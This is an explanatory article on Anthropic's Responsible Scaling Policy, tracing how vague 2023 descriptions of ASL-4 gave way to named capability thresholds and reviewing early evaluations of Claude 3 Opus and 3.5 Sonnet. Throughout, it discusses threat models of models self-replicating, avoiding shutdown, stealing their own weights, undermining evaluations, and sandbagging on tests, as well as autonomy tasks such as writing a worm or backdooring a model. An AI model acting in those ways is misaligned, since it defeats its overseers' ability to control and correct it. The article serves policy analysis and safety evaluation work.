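# How Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced general descriptions of ASL-4 and above with thresholds for named capabilities

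## AI Safety Levels and the policy they belong to

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a voluntary policy in which Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude family of AI models, states how it will manage catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic first issued it on 19 September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. The early versions use a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set the protections a model must have according to the danger it poses. In 2023 Anthropic defined the lower levels in some detail but described ASL-4 and above only in broad terms of misuse potential, autonomy and general ability. In October 2024 it began tying its safeguards to named capabilities instead, chiefly help with weapons of mass destruction and the automation of AI research.

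### The if-then promise

In a scaling policy, a developer names in advance a capability that a model might develop, and promises to pause training or release of any model that has it until certain protections are in place. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) used "scaling" to mean any broad increase in what models can do, whether from more computation in training or from better algorithms.

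Anthropic credited the scheme to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and ARC Evals, a team that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and became an independent nonprofit named METR in December 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week after Anthropic's policy, gives the example of a language model that could walk a would-be terrorist through the laboratory protocols for a biological weapon. Its developer would need a reliable way to stop users from getting that help, and security strong enough that no malicious actor could steal the model and remove the restrictions. If the developer couldn't reliably stop users from getting the help, it would have to withhold the model even from its own staff. If its security were too weak, it would have to secure the model as well as it could and develop no more models of that kind until its security was strong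 enough.

METR expected this conditional form to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought such worries premature, since both could accept a rule that halts development only where dangerous abilities appear. That holds only if the tests are accurate, and METR warned that the science of testing for catastrophic risks was very new and might produce constant false alarms or miss real warnings. It also expected voluntary promises to be insufficient. In October 2023 it edited its account after some readers worried that it would seem to present such policies as a good substitute for regulation.

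Anthropic promised to pause scaling, or delay the release of new models, whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to comply with the safety procedures for the relevant level. It also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the British government's call for such policies, describes the pause as perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP.

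Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had wanted the policy to make safeguards a requirement for launching models, so that its own growing organisation would treat them as urgent. It had also hoped that competitors would follow, and within a few months OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, such frameworks later served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

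### What counts as a catastrophe

The policy covers only the most extreme harms AI might do. In 2023 Anthropic defined catastrophic risk as the risk of large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened otherwise. The word "directly" excludes broader social processes in which AI plays an indirect part, which Anthropic called important but put outside the policy. Anthropic saw two main routes to catastrophe. People might deliberately misuse a model, for instance to build a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack, or a model might spread and act on its own in ways its designers never intended.

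The definition has since changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July version, gives no figures and uses the term for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. This matters when comparing thresholds across versions, because an attack that killed five thousand people would count as a catastrophe under the 2023 wording but might well not under the later one.

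### The levels and their model in biosafety

American laboratories that handle dangerous organisms work at one of four biosafety levels. The lowest requires only hand-washing and minimal protective equipment. The highest has the strictest containment and is for agents that cause life-threatening disease, such as the Ebola virus. Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on these, and each higher level requires stricter demonstrations of safety.

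Anthropic acknowledged a weakness in the analogy in the first version. The top biosafety levels cover specific pathogens that exist today, so researchers can study them before deciding how to contain them, but nobody had built the systems that the higher ASLs were meant to cover. Anthropic compared the process to "building the airplane while flying it" and adopted what it called iterative commitments. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 immediately and promised to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, ASL-5 before an ASL-4 model, and so on. In the meantime, it gave only a speculative sketch of ASL-4.

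ASL-1 is for models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program or a 2018 language model. ASL-2 is for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are not yet much use to an attacker. For example, a model might give information about biological weapons that a search engine could not find, but too unreliably to help in practice. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its leading model at the time, at ASL-2.

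ASL-3 covers models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse if people had access to them, or that show a low-level ability to act autonomously. Anthropic measured the increase in misuse risk against what people can already do with search engines and textbooks. It left other companies' language models out of that baseline so that developers could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. It allowed that a model might later drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if, for example, society's defences against biological attack improved.

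In 2023, Anthropic intended "ASL-3" mainly as the name of a set of safety measures, but it also called a model "an ASL-3 model" if its abilities called for those measures. Since October 2024, it has used the term only for the measures.

### Deployment measures and the security of weights

Those safeguards fall into two groups. Deployment measures govern how customers and the company's own staff use a model. They include training the model to refuse harmful requests, running software that detects misuse, and restricting who may use certain functions. Security measures, which Anthropic called containment measures in 2023, protect the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's filters, and can probably retrain it cheaply to stop refusing.

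The two groups therefore address different dangers, and a developer could be strong in one and weak in the other. At ASL-2, Anthropic undertook to protect its weights against opportunistic attackers. At ASL-3, it promised security that would make theft unlikely for attackers without state backing and expensive for states. The ASL-3 deployment standard required that world-class experts attack the model with all its protections switched on, for at least dozens of hours per subject, and fail to get help that significantly enabled catastrophic misuse. A promise only to run this test would have been much weaker, because a company could run it, get bad results and release the model anyway.

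### How a developer tells where a model stands

All of this depends on *evaluations*, which test whether a model has a dangerous ability. In one example from the 2023 policy, the tester gives a model control of a computer and asks it to write a simple worm, a program that copies itself to other, badly protected machines on the same network. Anthropic meant its evaluations as warning signs, so it set them to trigger somewhat below the level of ability that would cause real concern.

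A model may do poorly on a test only because the tester did not try hard enough. *Elicitation* means drawing out a model's best performance through better prompts, extra training or access to tools. A model that refuses to answer a question about a pathogen may still know the answer, and someone who stole the weights could retrain it to reply. Anthropic therefore counted a model as ASL-3 if it could reach the relevant ability with further work costing less than 1% of the cost of its original training, and planned to test versions trained to be as helpful as possible.

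The timing of tests depended on *effective compute*, a measure that combines the computation used in training with gains from better algorithms. For example, if a model is trained with three times the computation of its predecessor, using methods that make that computation three times as productive, effective compute rises ninefold. Anthropic promised to evaluate its models after every fourfold increase, and also every three months to catch improvements made after the main training. It aimed for a sixfold safety buffer between the point where a test would trigger and the point of real danger. In theory, a model that narrowly missed the trigger could then grow fourfold before its next test without becoming dangerous, but the buffer turned out to be difficult to measure.

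An *affirmative case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough or falls short of a threshold. The developer has the burden of proof. If a model fails a test of its ability to plan a chemical attack, for example, the score is evidence, but an affirmative case would also explain why the test resembles the real task and why an attacker with better prompts could not do much better. Anthropic compared the policy to the testing of cars and aircraft, where a manufacturer has to show that a product is safe before selling it. In 2023 it used the phrase "affirmative case" for an argument it expected to need at ASL-4, that its models would not try to undermine its safety measures. From 2024 it also required an affirmative case to show that a model was far enough from a threshold.

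### Who can change the policy

Anthropic's board of directors approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that can elect members of the board. This has been the rule since 2023. Under the current text, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose the changes, and the board does not need the Trust's consent to approve them. Anthropic must publish each new version, with a record of the differences, no later than the day it takes effect.

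If the board decides to replace the policy's wording, no outsider can hold Anthropic to the old version. In 2023 the company wrote that it might substantially loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (a personal post about the 2026 rewrite, not a company statement) says that Anthropic could always revise the policy, although it was easy to get the impression that it had bound itself for good. The commitment to pause is best read as a serious statement of intent, with a public procedure for changing it.

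### General levels and named capabilities

Anthropic has set the triggers for its if-then commitments in two ways. One is by general level, which describes how capable, autonomous or dangerous a system is overall, such as "low-level autonomous capabilities". The other is by named capability, such as the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon. A general description can cover dangers that nobody has listed, but it leads to long arguments about whether a given model fits it. Experts can build tests for a named capability, but they may miss a danger that isn't on the list.

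The 2023 policy mixed general descriptions with specific tests. Its autonomy condition for ASL-3 included a list of sample tasks and a pass mark of 50%, while its misuse condition was a substantial increase in catastrophic risk, not limited to one kind of weapon. Meeting either condition moved a model to ASL-3 as a whole, with all the security and deployment measures of that level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) instead sets capability thresholds for when protections must become stronger and specifies the safeguards required at each one. One capability may therefore require better security without stricter deployment measures. Anthropic described this as applying safeguards to specific capabilities "rather than broad model categories".

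### Versions of the policy

Anthropic lists nine versions, with these effective dates:

- **1.0, 19 September 2023:** the original policy, with ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and a sketch of ASL-4.
- **2.0, 15 October 2024:** capability thresholds and required safeguards; "ASL" now means safeguards only.
- **2.1, 31 March 2025:** a further weapons threshold, two separate thresholds for AI research, and an end to the promise to define each next level in advance.
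- **2.2, 14 May 2025:** a narrower ASL-3 security standard, which no longer covers sophisticated insiders.
- **3.0, 24 February 2026:** a complete rewrite, with periodic public Risk Reports and separate sets of company plans and industry-wide recommendations.
- **3.1, 2 April 2026:** a clearer threshold for automated research, and a statement that Anthropic may pause even where the policy does not require it.
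- **3.2, 29 April 2026:** new powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust over external review of Risk Reports.
- **3.3, 26 May 2026:** a revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.
- **3.4, 8 July 2026:** another revision of the automated-research threshold, and new rules on who sees unredacted Risk Reports.

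## What the 2023 policy said about ASL-4 and above

The first version of the policy runs to more than twenty pages, but its account of ASL-4 fills little more than one. The account comes at the end of the main text, under the heading "Early Thoughts on ASL-4 and Higher". Anthropic began it by saying that it was too early to define the level's capabilities or safeguards with any confidence, because experience with ASL-2 and ASL-3 models would probably change them. It called its description "an early guess". Near the front of the policy, Anthropic had already warned that its guesses about higher levels would probably bear little resemblance to the final version.

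### Three criteria and a summary

Anthropic guessed that ASL-4 would involve at least one of three things, which concern misuse, replication and AI research.

The misuse criterion would be met when AI models became the main source of national security risk in a major field, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, rather than only adding to it. Anthropic wrote that security professionals discussing cybersecurity, for example, would then mainly mean attacks that AI carried out or assisted. It added that a related criterion could be whether releasing the system without safeguards could cause millions of deaths, roughly a thousand times the "thousands of deaths" in the policy's definition of a catastrophe.

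The replication criterion describes a model that is "unambiguously capable" of copying itself, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown in the real world indefinitely, though people could still stop or control it with focused effort. ASL-3 required only early signs of this ability in the laboratory. Anthropic thought an ASL-3 model would be unlikely to survive in the real world, or to get past even simple measures to prevent it from stealing its own weights.

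The research criterion is mainly about theft. It covers a model whose weights would be "a massive boost" to a malicious AI development program. For example, a hostile group that stole the weights might become much more likely to build a system that met another ASL-4 criterion within a given time.

Anthropic then summarized an ASL-4 system as one that beats the best people in some "key areas of concern", though not in everything, and that lacks some of what it would need to survive in the long term against concerted human resistance. This summary doesn't quite match the list above it. For example, a model could become the main source of cyberattacks because it was cheap and millions of unskilled people used it, even if it never equalled the best human hackers. Anthropic did not say whether the summary or the list should decide such a case.

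In a footnote elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic wrote that at levels above ASL-3 it would consider how to avoid strengthening states and about ten non-state groups that have the resources or support of a state. It had left those groups out of the misuse condition for ASL-3, which was mainly about help to attackers without state backing.

### ASL-5 had no description

In the 2023 policy's summary table, the row for ASL-4 contains only a promise to define it later, and the row for ASL-5 and above contains three dots. Anthropic expected levels beyond ASL-4 but made "no attempt to define them yet". It noted only that a system might rank above ASL-4 if it could survive in the long term against concerted human resistance or entirely automate scientific research.

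The announcement that accompanied the policy was even vaguer. Anthropic (2023) wrote there that ASL-4 and higher were too far from present systems to define, but would probably involve "qualitative escalations" in the potential for catastrophic misuse and in autonomy. This description covers every level from ASL-4 up without distinguishing between them. Anthropic repeated the phrase in its response to the British government.

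The idea that ASL-5 means superhuman AI probably comes from Anthropic's staff, who used the term more freely than the policy did. *The Checklist* (2024), an essay by Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group there, treats ASL-4 as roughly the level of near-human autonomy and plausibly catastrophic misuse, and ASL-5 as the level for models that are "broadly superhuman". Bowman wrote that nothing in the essay was a firm commitment by Anthropic. He also pointed out that the levels stand for the protections a model needs, so they might not match models' general capabilities. Two months later, after Anthropic had replaced the 2023 text, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly said in an interview that ASL-5 would be the point where models could exceed humanity at any of the tasks in question (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*).

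Spoken accounts of ASL-4 also varied. *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, delivered in November 2023, give two rough triggers: a model reaches near-human autonomy, or it becomes the world's main source of at least one serious global security threat. Near-human autonomy seems a lower bar than indefinite survival in the real world, and Amodei did not mention the research criterion.

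### How general the description was

General descriptions and named capabilities differ by degree, and the 2023 text on ASL-4 already had elements of both. The misuse criterion gave cyberattacks and biological weapons as examples, and the research criterion named a single activity. Replication is a fairly specific ability, and testers can break it into smaller ones, such as earning money or setting up a server.

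The criteria set the level within each domain in general terms. They describe effects on the world, such as a share of all national security risk or a boost to other people's research, but do not specify what a model would have to do in a test to show that it could have those effects. The one-sentence summary is more general still, since "key areas of concern" could mean almost anything, and the only domains it names for "qualitative escalations" are misuse and autonomy.

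The policy was more specific about ASL-3. Its autonomy condition had a numerical test, with written rules for success on each task. Its misuse condition had no numerical threshold, but an appendix explained how Anthropic hoped to develop a test. For each domain, Anthropic would work out who might attack, by what method and with what consequences. It would then identify which improvements in a model's abilities would make that risk unacceptable, and look for measurable signs that a model had those abilities or would soon have them. Anthropic admitted that experts disagreed about each of these steps. For ASL-4, it wrote only that the methods would probably be similar but "much more involved".

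### Who could say that a model had reached ASL-4

Bowman proposed a test for a well-written scaling policy. If another AI developer adopted a copy of it as binding and put someone in charge who thought worries about advanced AI were mostly nonsense, outsiders should still be able to trust the developer to behave safely, or at least to see any failure easily. Under the 1.0 wording on ASL-4, such a sceptic could deny, without obvious bad faith, that a model had met any of the three criteria. However, Anthropic never meant that wording to work as a finished rule, so it would be unfair to judge it as one.

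The misuse criterion is particularly difficult to apply to a single model because Anthropic worded it to require that AI models in general had become the main source of risk. Attackers using only other companies' models could bring that about, and it would then be unclear which of Anthropic's models, if any, belonged at ASL-4. Government agencies and security companies see enough cyberattacks to estimate what share involve AI, though they would have to decide whether to count an attacker who used a chatbot only to tidy up a fraudulent email. But they can make that estimate only after the attacks, and the policy needed a warning during training. Large biological attacks are too rare for such a share to be meaningful, so experts would have to compare two forecasts.

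In *Responsible Scaling*, written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) compared the policy with British government guidance. They found the misuse thresholds for both ASL-3 and ASL-4 too vague to verify, because experts could easily disagree about what they meant. They also objected that "primary source" is a relative measure. On their reading, a model reaches ASL-4 when the risk from AI in some domain equals the risk from everything else. They cited an estimate that, without AI, the chance of a bioweapons disaster killing more than a thousand people is above 1% a year, so AI would have to add at least another 1% a year before ASL-4 applied. The most lenient limit they found in other industries for events that kill at least a thousand people was one in ten thousand a year, a hundred times lower than 1%.

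A relative threshold also moves when the non-AI risk changes. If advances in biotechnology raised the non-AI risk to 10% a year, the risk from AI would have to reach 10% as well to cross the threshold. If better defences reduced the non-AI risk, AI could cross the threshold without becoming more dangerous. Because estimates of the non-AI risk differ, Anderson-Samways and colleagues also feared that an unscrupulous company would choose whichever estimate suited it.

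They preferred an absolute limit, tentatively somewhere between one in ten thousand and one in ten billion such events a year, though they acknowledged that very low probabilities are hard to measure. This is a serious problem for their proposal. A number would define the threshold, but experts would probably still disagree about whether a model had reached it, because nobody can test a model for a one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing an epidemic. Anthropic's alternative wording, about millions of deaths, doesn't depend on a changing baseline and applies to one system at a time. It still needs a probability, because "could cause" covers both likely and remote outcomes.

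In *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a long review, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a simpler objection to the misuse criterion. He thought its threshold was a reasonable order of magnitude, but he wanted to judge a model by what it enables people to do, regardless of how that compares with other threats. He also asked what level of persuasive ability should count. None of the three criteria mentions this danger.

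The replication criterion comes closest to being testable in a laboratory. Testers can check whether a model can rent a server, pay for it and start a copy of itself there, and the ASL-3 tasks were simpler steps towards that. Showing that a model could last "indefinitely" is harder, because every test has to end and no responsible tester would release a model onto the internet to see how long it lasted. The upper limit, that focused human effort could still stop the model, also depends on the people, who would have to notice it in time and might have to get cloud companies in several countries to act together.

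Mowshowitz doubted that a model would stay between those two limits for long. He thought a model that could keep itself running indefinitely could probably do much else, including persuading people to help it, and that there would soon be no practical way to regain control. If he is right, a developer might not get good evidence that its model was at ASL-4 until shortly before the model went beyond it.

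To apply the research criterion, someone would have to pick a malicious program and estimate its chance of building a dangerous system within, say, two years, both with and without the stolen weights. Few people outside such a program would know its staff or computing power, and an intelligence agency that did know would probably not publish it. Anthropic gave no figure for "massive". Its one example also measures the boost by the chance of building a system that meets the other criteria, so it is as vague as they are. The closest available evidence would probably be how much faster Anthropic's own researchers worked with the model than without it. But Anthropic has skilled staff and a great deal of computing power, and a poorer program might gain much more or much less from the same weights.

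### The sketched safeguards

Anthropic did not yet know the right safeguards for ASL-4 either, but it thought a guess would help it start preparing early. Parts of that guess are more concrete than its criteria for ASL-4.

At ASL-3, Anthropic had promised to make stealing the model's weights expensive for states. At ASL-4, theft should be "prohibitively costly" for them, even with help from a significant number of employees and the model itself. That would take better security than the strongest technology companies had in 2023. Anthropic's examples included sealed rooms like those where American intelligence agencies handle classified material, and test attacks by people who already have access to privileged internal accounts. Anthropic expected to need new security research and several years of planning.

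The other major requirement was an affirmative case that the models would not try, on their own initiative, to undermine Anthropic's safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. At ASL-3, it was enough that experts failed to get dangerous help from the model. The announcement suggested interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, as one possible source of evidence for the stronger claim. Researchers might use it to show from a model's mechanisms that the model was unlikely to behave in certain catastrophic ways. Anthropic called this an unsolved research problem.

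How demanding this would be depends on what counts as a case. A reader commenting on Amodei's summit remarks distinguished a strong version from a weak one. In the strong version, developers understand the system well enough to give something close to a formal guarantee. In the weak version, they call a model safe because testers could not break it with existing techniques. The 2023 wording doesn't rule out the weak version, although Amodei said the case would probably need a detailed and precise understanding of the model's internals. Anderson-Samways and colleagues thought a foolproof case might be close to impossible without better ways to find the limits of a model's abilities and to detect a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims.

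Anthropic wrote that evaluators would have to consider whether a model could systematically undermine the evaluation if it had reason to, and that it would be hard to predict what many cooperating copies of the model could do with significant resources. It added that higher levels might call for more frequent tests, for example after every doubling of effective compute instead of every fourfold increase.

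Automated systems would monitor all internal and external use of an ASL-4 model for attempts to cause harm, copy out the weights or alter training runs. An alarm should trigger a shutdown procedure, and expert attackers should confirm that the model couldn't do harm before the shutdown took effect. External audits should support these measures, because much of the harm from a mistake at an ASL-4 laboratory would fall on people outside it. Anderson-Samways and colleagues argued that outside checks should start no later than ASL-3 and cover the results of individual evaluations as well as the methods.

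Anthropic attached all of these measures to the level as a whole. If a model reached ASL-4 only because it was so useful for cyberattacks, the sketch would still require an affirmative case about the model's intentions.

### Why Anthropic left the level open

Anthropic thought definitions of all the future levels, written in 2023, "would almost certainly not stand the test of time". Nick Joseph, a co-founder who ran the training of its models, explained why in an interview with 80,000 Hours in May 2024. He said people had often claimed that a particular ability, such as playing chess, would mean AI had reached human level, and had turned out to be wrong. Even the ASL-3 tests had been difficult to get right, and he expected Anthropic to do better as it came closer to the relevant abilities and had more information. Joseph also discussed sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on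 a test. He hoped weaker models would try this and fail, which would give a warning before stronger models could succeed, but he said this was not certain.

Amodei still defended the decision to wait in November 2024. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that it had proved wise, because even ASL-3 was hard to know in detail and Anthropic wanted as much time as possible. He also thought it dangerous to raise false alarms by putting heavy burdens on plainly harmless models.

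Critics accepted some of this but thought the gap was too large. Mowshowitz compared the ASL-4 passage to an IOU. He thought Anthropic's guess was much better than none, but asked for at least a list of signs that a model might be at ASL-4. He also quoted Paul Christiano, the researcher whose work had inspired the policy. Christiano counted the preliminary guidance among the policy's strengths, but said that more clarity about ASL-4 would be a major improvement because people could then examine and debate the conditions. If that wasn't possible, he wanted a more concrete process for deciding whether a set of safeguards was adequate. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected that Anthropic had only promised to say later under what conditions it would scale to ASL-4 or beyond.

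Anthropic's own estimates support the critics' argument about timing. Anthropic expected the ASL-3 requirements to become relevant within a year or two, and ASL-4 security to need several years of planning. A company that waited until ASL-3 to define ASL-4 might therefore lack a clear target for its security work until it was already late to start. Bowman similarly argued that tests take many attempts to get right, so developers should begin trying them out while they still seem premature. He also thought that too much detail too early could commit a company to expensive and useless work.

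In the 2023 policy, Anthropic set itself a deadline by committing to "define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models", meaning before it continued training a model that had triggered the ASL-3 tests. It backed this commitment by also promising not to resume training a model close to the next level until it had defined that level and put the security for it in place. If a model had already passed the next level during training, the company would immediately lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them.

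Anthropic was less clear about how much it had to write by the deadline. In the policy's more detailed passages, it promised to define ASL-4 capabilities and a way to test for warning signs. In the announcement, it said it had also committed to writing the ASL-4 safeguards before it reached ASL-3, which is much more work. It later dropped the promise to define each next level in advance.

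## The first year of testing under the 2023 policy

The 2023 policy only outlined ASL-4, so Anthropic's tests in the first year concerned the boundary between ASL-2 and ASL-3. The policy set only one fixed threshold for that boundary, for a test of whether a model could carry out long computer tasks alone. Anthropic had to work out thresholds for misuse during testing. Before it rewrote the policy in October 2024, it tested two leading models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found several of the policy's rules hard to follow.

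### How the autonomy test worked

The test looked for early signs that a model could survive and spread without human help. Anthropic broke that ability into simpler skills, such as gaining resources, navigating computer systems, and making and carrying out plans. It wanted tasks that a competent but not world-class specialist could finish in about two to eight hours.

The policy listed five tasks as placeholders: writing the simple worm described earlier, impersonating an online service, breaking into a deliberately flawed server, retraining an open model to misbehave in one situation, and adding a feature to an existing program. For each attempt, the model had a command line with internet access and about $1,000 of computation, roughly the cost of a human expert for eight hours. The tester could not clarify the instructions. When the model failed, someone had to read the record and work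 out why, in case a better setup would have stopped it from giving up or getting stuck in a loop.

A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries. Anthropic reasoned that developers could probably raise a 10% success rate much higher without great difficulty. A model met the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks, which means three out of five. Here are invented results for two models:

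| | Model A: successes in ten tries | Model B: successes in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Task 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Task 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Task 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Task 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks passed | 3 of 5 (60%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Successful attempts | 5 of 50 (10%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |

Model A meets the threshold and Model B does not, although B succeeds four times as often. That result is reasonable for an early warning, since a model that can occasionally do many tasks may soon do them reliably. But a model that was perfectly reliable at two dangerous tasks would not meet the threshold.

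The test was fairly sensitive. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each try, its chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the tries and tasks are independent, it will pass three or more of the five tasks about 77% of the time. With a 5% chance per try, that falls to about 32%. But with only five tasks, the result depends a good deal on luck, and replacing one task could change it.

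It was also unclear what the 50% mark meant. The policy's main text used it to define the autonomy condition for ASL-3, but an appendix called it a conservative warning sign that left a safety buffer. A model that passed three tasks might therefore be at ASL-3 already, or only getting close. Anthropic later called the warning mark a "yellow line" and the level that required stronger protections a "red line". In *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, a 2024 discussion on LessWrong, a commenter who had contributed to Anthropic's estimates explained that a model reaching a yellow line would require Anthropic to pause until it had either stronger protections or new tests showing that the model was below the red line. Anthropic could therefore respond to a yellow line by developing a harder test, although the policy also required a thorough analysis and a revision of the published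 text before training resumed.

### The interval, the buffer and the elicitation budget

Suppose a model would become dangerous at 24 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the test should trigger at 4 units. A model tested just below 4 units would not trigger it, and would be tested again after a fourfold increase in effective compute, at just under 16 units. Training could then continue safely toward 24 units while the testers worked.

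For the buffer to work, Anthropic had to know how test scores related to effective compute. It said it chose the 50% mark to provide the buffer, but gave no calculation. Checking that choice would require predicting how many tasks a model with six times the effective compute would pass, which is difficult if abilities appear suddenly. The rule about testing every three months was also ambiguous, and one commenter in the LessWrong discussion asked whether it applied during training or only afterwards.

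The 1% elicitation budget was also hard to apply. If a model cost $100 million to train, Anthropic had to estimate what the model could do after up to $1 million of further work. But if a tester spent $200,000 and found nothing, a dangerous ability might still emerge with the full $1 million. Anthropic acknowledged in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2024) that it could not guarantee it had drawn out every relevant ability. It also saw no clear distinction between trying extremely hard to elicit a dangerous ability and training the model to have it.

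### Claude 3 Opus

Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, after what it called the first full test of its evaluation process. According to the *Claude 3 Model Card*, the company ran several rounds of tests on a version of the model that refused fewer requests, checking its capabilities in autonomy, biological weapons and cyberattacks. It found no signs of catastrophic risk and classed the model as ASL-2.

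Opus passed at most two of the five autonomy tasks (40%). It passed an easier version of the impersonation task that did not require it to register a web address and set up the service there. In the retraining task, it built a dataset and retrained a smaller model, but could not get training to work across several processors. Most of its failures came from simple mistakes, invented facts, and an inability to correct errors or keep trying new approaches.

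Anthropic sometimes used only an easier version of a task, because a model that failed it would also fail the full one. It also sometimes stopped before ten tries when the model repeatedly made no meaningful progress. Fewer failures are weaker statistical evidence that a model can't do a task, since a model with a one-in-ten chance of success on each try would fail five in a row 59% of the time. Anthropic was relying on how the model failed as well as how many times.

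Anthropic found it difficult to set a strict threshold for biology with confidence, so it chose a fairly low one that would prompt a discussion with experts. The model would reach it by making people below expert level more than 25% more accurate on questions relevant to biological weapons than people using Google alone, or by improving on Claude 2.1, an earlier model, by 25% on either of two sets of questions. Opus did neither. Without safeguards, it made people slightly more accurate and somewhat faster than an internet search did, and with safeguards it made no difference. It beat Claude 2.1 on a new multiple-choice test but did worse on some biological design questions, which Anthropic took as a sign that it had not drawn out the model's full ability.

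To reach the cyberattack threshold, the model had to succeed at least once in five tries in two of six classes of difficult test, and security researchers had to agree that it had shown real insight. It scored 30% on one task that involved finding a software flaw, but only with substantial hints, and the researchers were not concerned.

These tests were already specific to each domain. The 2023 misuse condition covered any kind of weapon, but testers needed questions they could ask people with and without a model. So Anthropic was using separate thresholds for biology and cyberattacks about seven months before it reorganized its policy around named capabilities.

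Anthropic's teams were not confident that the results would last. In a passage of their evaluations report quoted in the LessWrong discussion, they informally estimated that with three more months of elicitation work and no further pretraining, the model had roughly a 30% chance of passing the yellow line for autonomy, a 30% chance of passing at least one for CBRN weapons, and a 5% chance of passing those for cyberattacks.

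A reader asked how high such a probability would have to be before Anthropic treated the line as already crossed. The commenter who had contributed to the estimates thought Anthropic could reasonably continue at any probability, because the yellow lines already included a buffer. The commenter added that tying a pause to the forecasts would distort them, and that the 30% partly reflected uncertainty about the next round's tests. The 1% rule covered only techniques known at the time, so Anthropic did not have to count methods not yet invented. But some of the three months' work would presumably have gone into using known methods better, and the policy did not say how much uncertainty about those improvements was acceptable.

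### ASL-4 in the May 2024 post

Two months after releasing Opus, Anthropic restated its policy in terms of "Red Line Capabilities", abilities that would make a model too dangerous to store or release under existing protections. It promised to publish these capabilities and either show that its models lacked them or act as if the models had them.

Before starting any work that required ASL-3 protections, Anthropic would also publish a new list of Red Line Capabilities, for which those protections would not be enough and ASL-4 would be required. The 2023 sketch described an ASL-4 system as one that beat the best people in some key areas of concern, while the May post used ASL-4 to mean a higher standard of protection. Anthropic did not yet list the capabilities that would require it. It wrote that ASL-3 would be insufficient for capabilities that would enable states or groups with substantial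 state backing, and that its teams were building tests for abilities beyond what ASL-3 could handle.

In the post, Anthropic also promised to define the capabilities and their tests in advance. For safeguards, it thought a high-level sketch would be most practical, along with standards that the finished measures would have to meet, because it worried that overly specific requirements would not last. But it saw value in naming unacceptable test results beforehand, even if the thresholds were somewhat crude or arbitrary, because commercial pressure might otherwise lead it to relax its standards.

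### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, outperformed Opus but did not represent a fourfold increase in effective compute, so the fourfold rule alone would not have required a full round of tests. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* reports that the new model solved 64% of the problems in an internal programming test, compared with 38% for Opus. A large gain in one relevant skill could therefore come between scheduled tests. Anthropic tested the model anyway, partly because the company still had much to learn about how often to test.

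The company's tests covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. For autonomy, it used automatically checked programming problems, similar to the internal test, instead of the five placeholder tasks. This made the test easier to repeat, but being able to write good code doesn't necessarily mean a model can gain resources and avoid shutdown. If the model had exceeded a threshold in any domain, a council of the Responsible Scaling Officer, Anthropic's test leaders and outside experts would have decided whether to test further or strengthen protections.

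Sonnet was more capable than Opus in areas relevant to these risks but stayed below the thresholds, and Anthropic classed it as ASL-2. The addendum gives no scores for the risk tests. Anthropic ran them on a model trained to refuse harmful requests. It used research techniques to get answers without refusals, but acknowledged that the results might still understate the model's abilities. The British government's AI Safety Institute also tested a nearly finished version and shared its results with its American counterpart. METR did an initial study of the model's autonomy.

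### The shortfalls Anthropic admitted

When Anthropic replaced the policy in October 2024, it reviewed the policy's first year and listed four failures to meet the full letter of the requirements.

Anthropic had finished its most recent tests three days after the three-month deadline. It said the extra time had allowed better elicitation of the model's capabilities, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The delay was trivial, but the longer interval gave improvements made after training twice as long to build up between tests.

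Anthropic had also replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without updating the policy. The 2023 text had said that the tasks would almost certainly change, but Anthropic acknowledged that readers could take it to require a formal update too. It thought the new tests better measured work that takes an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic did not name the model, but the programming tests for Claude 3.5 Sonnet fit this description. A fixed pass mark of 50% is of limited use to outsiders if the company can change the tasks without announcing it.

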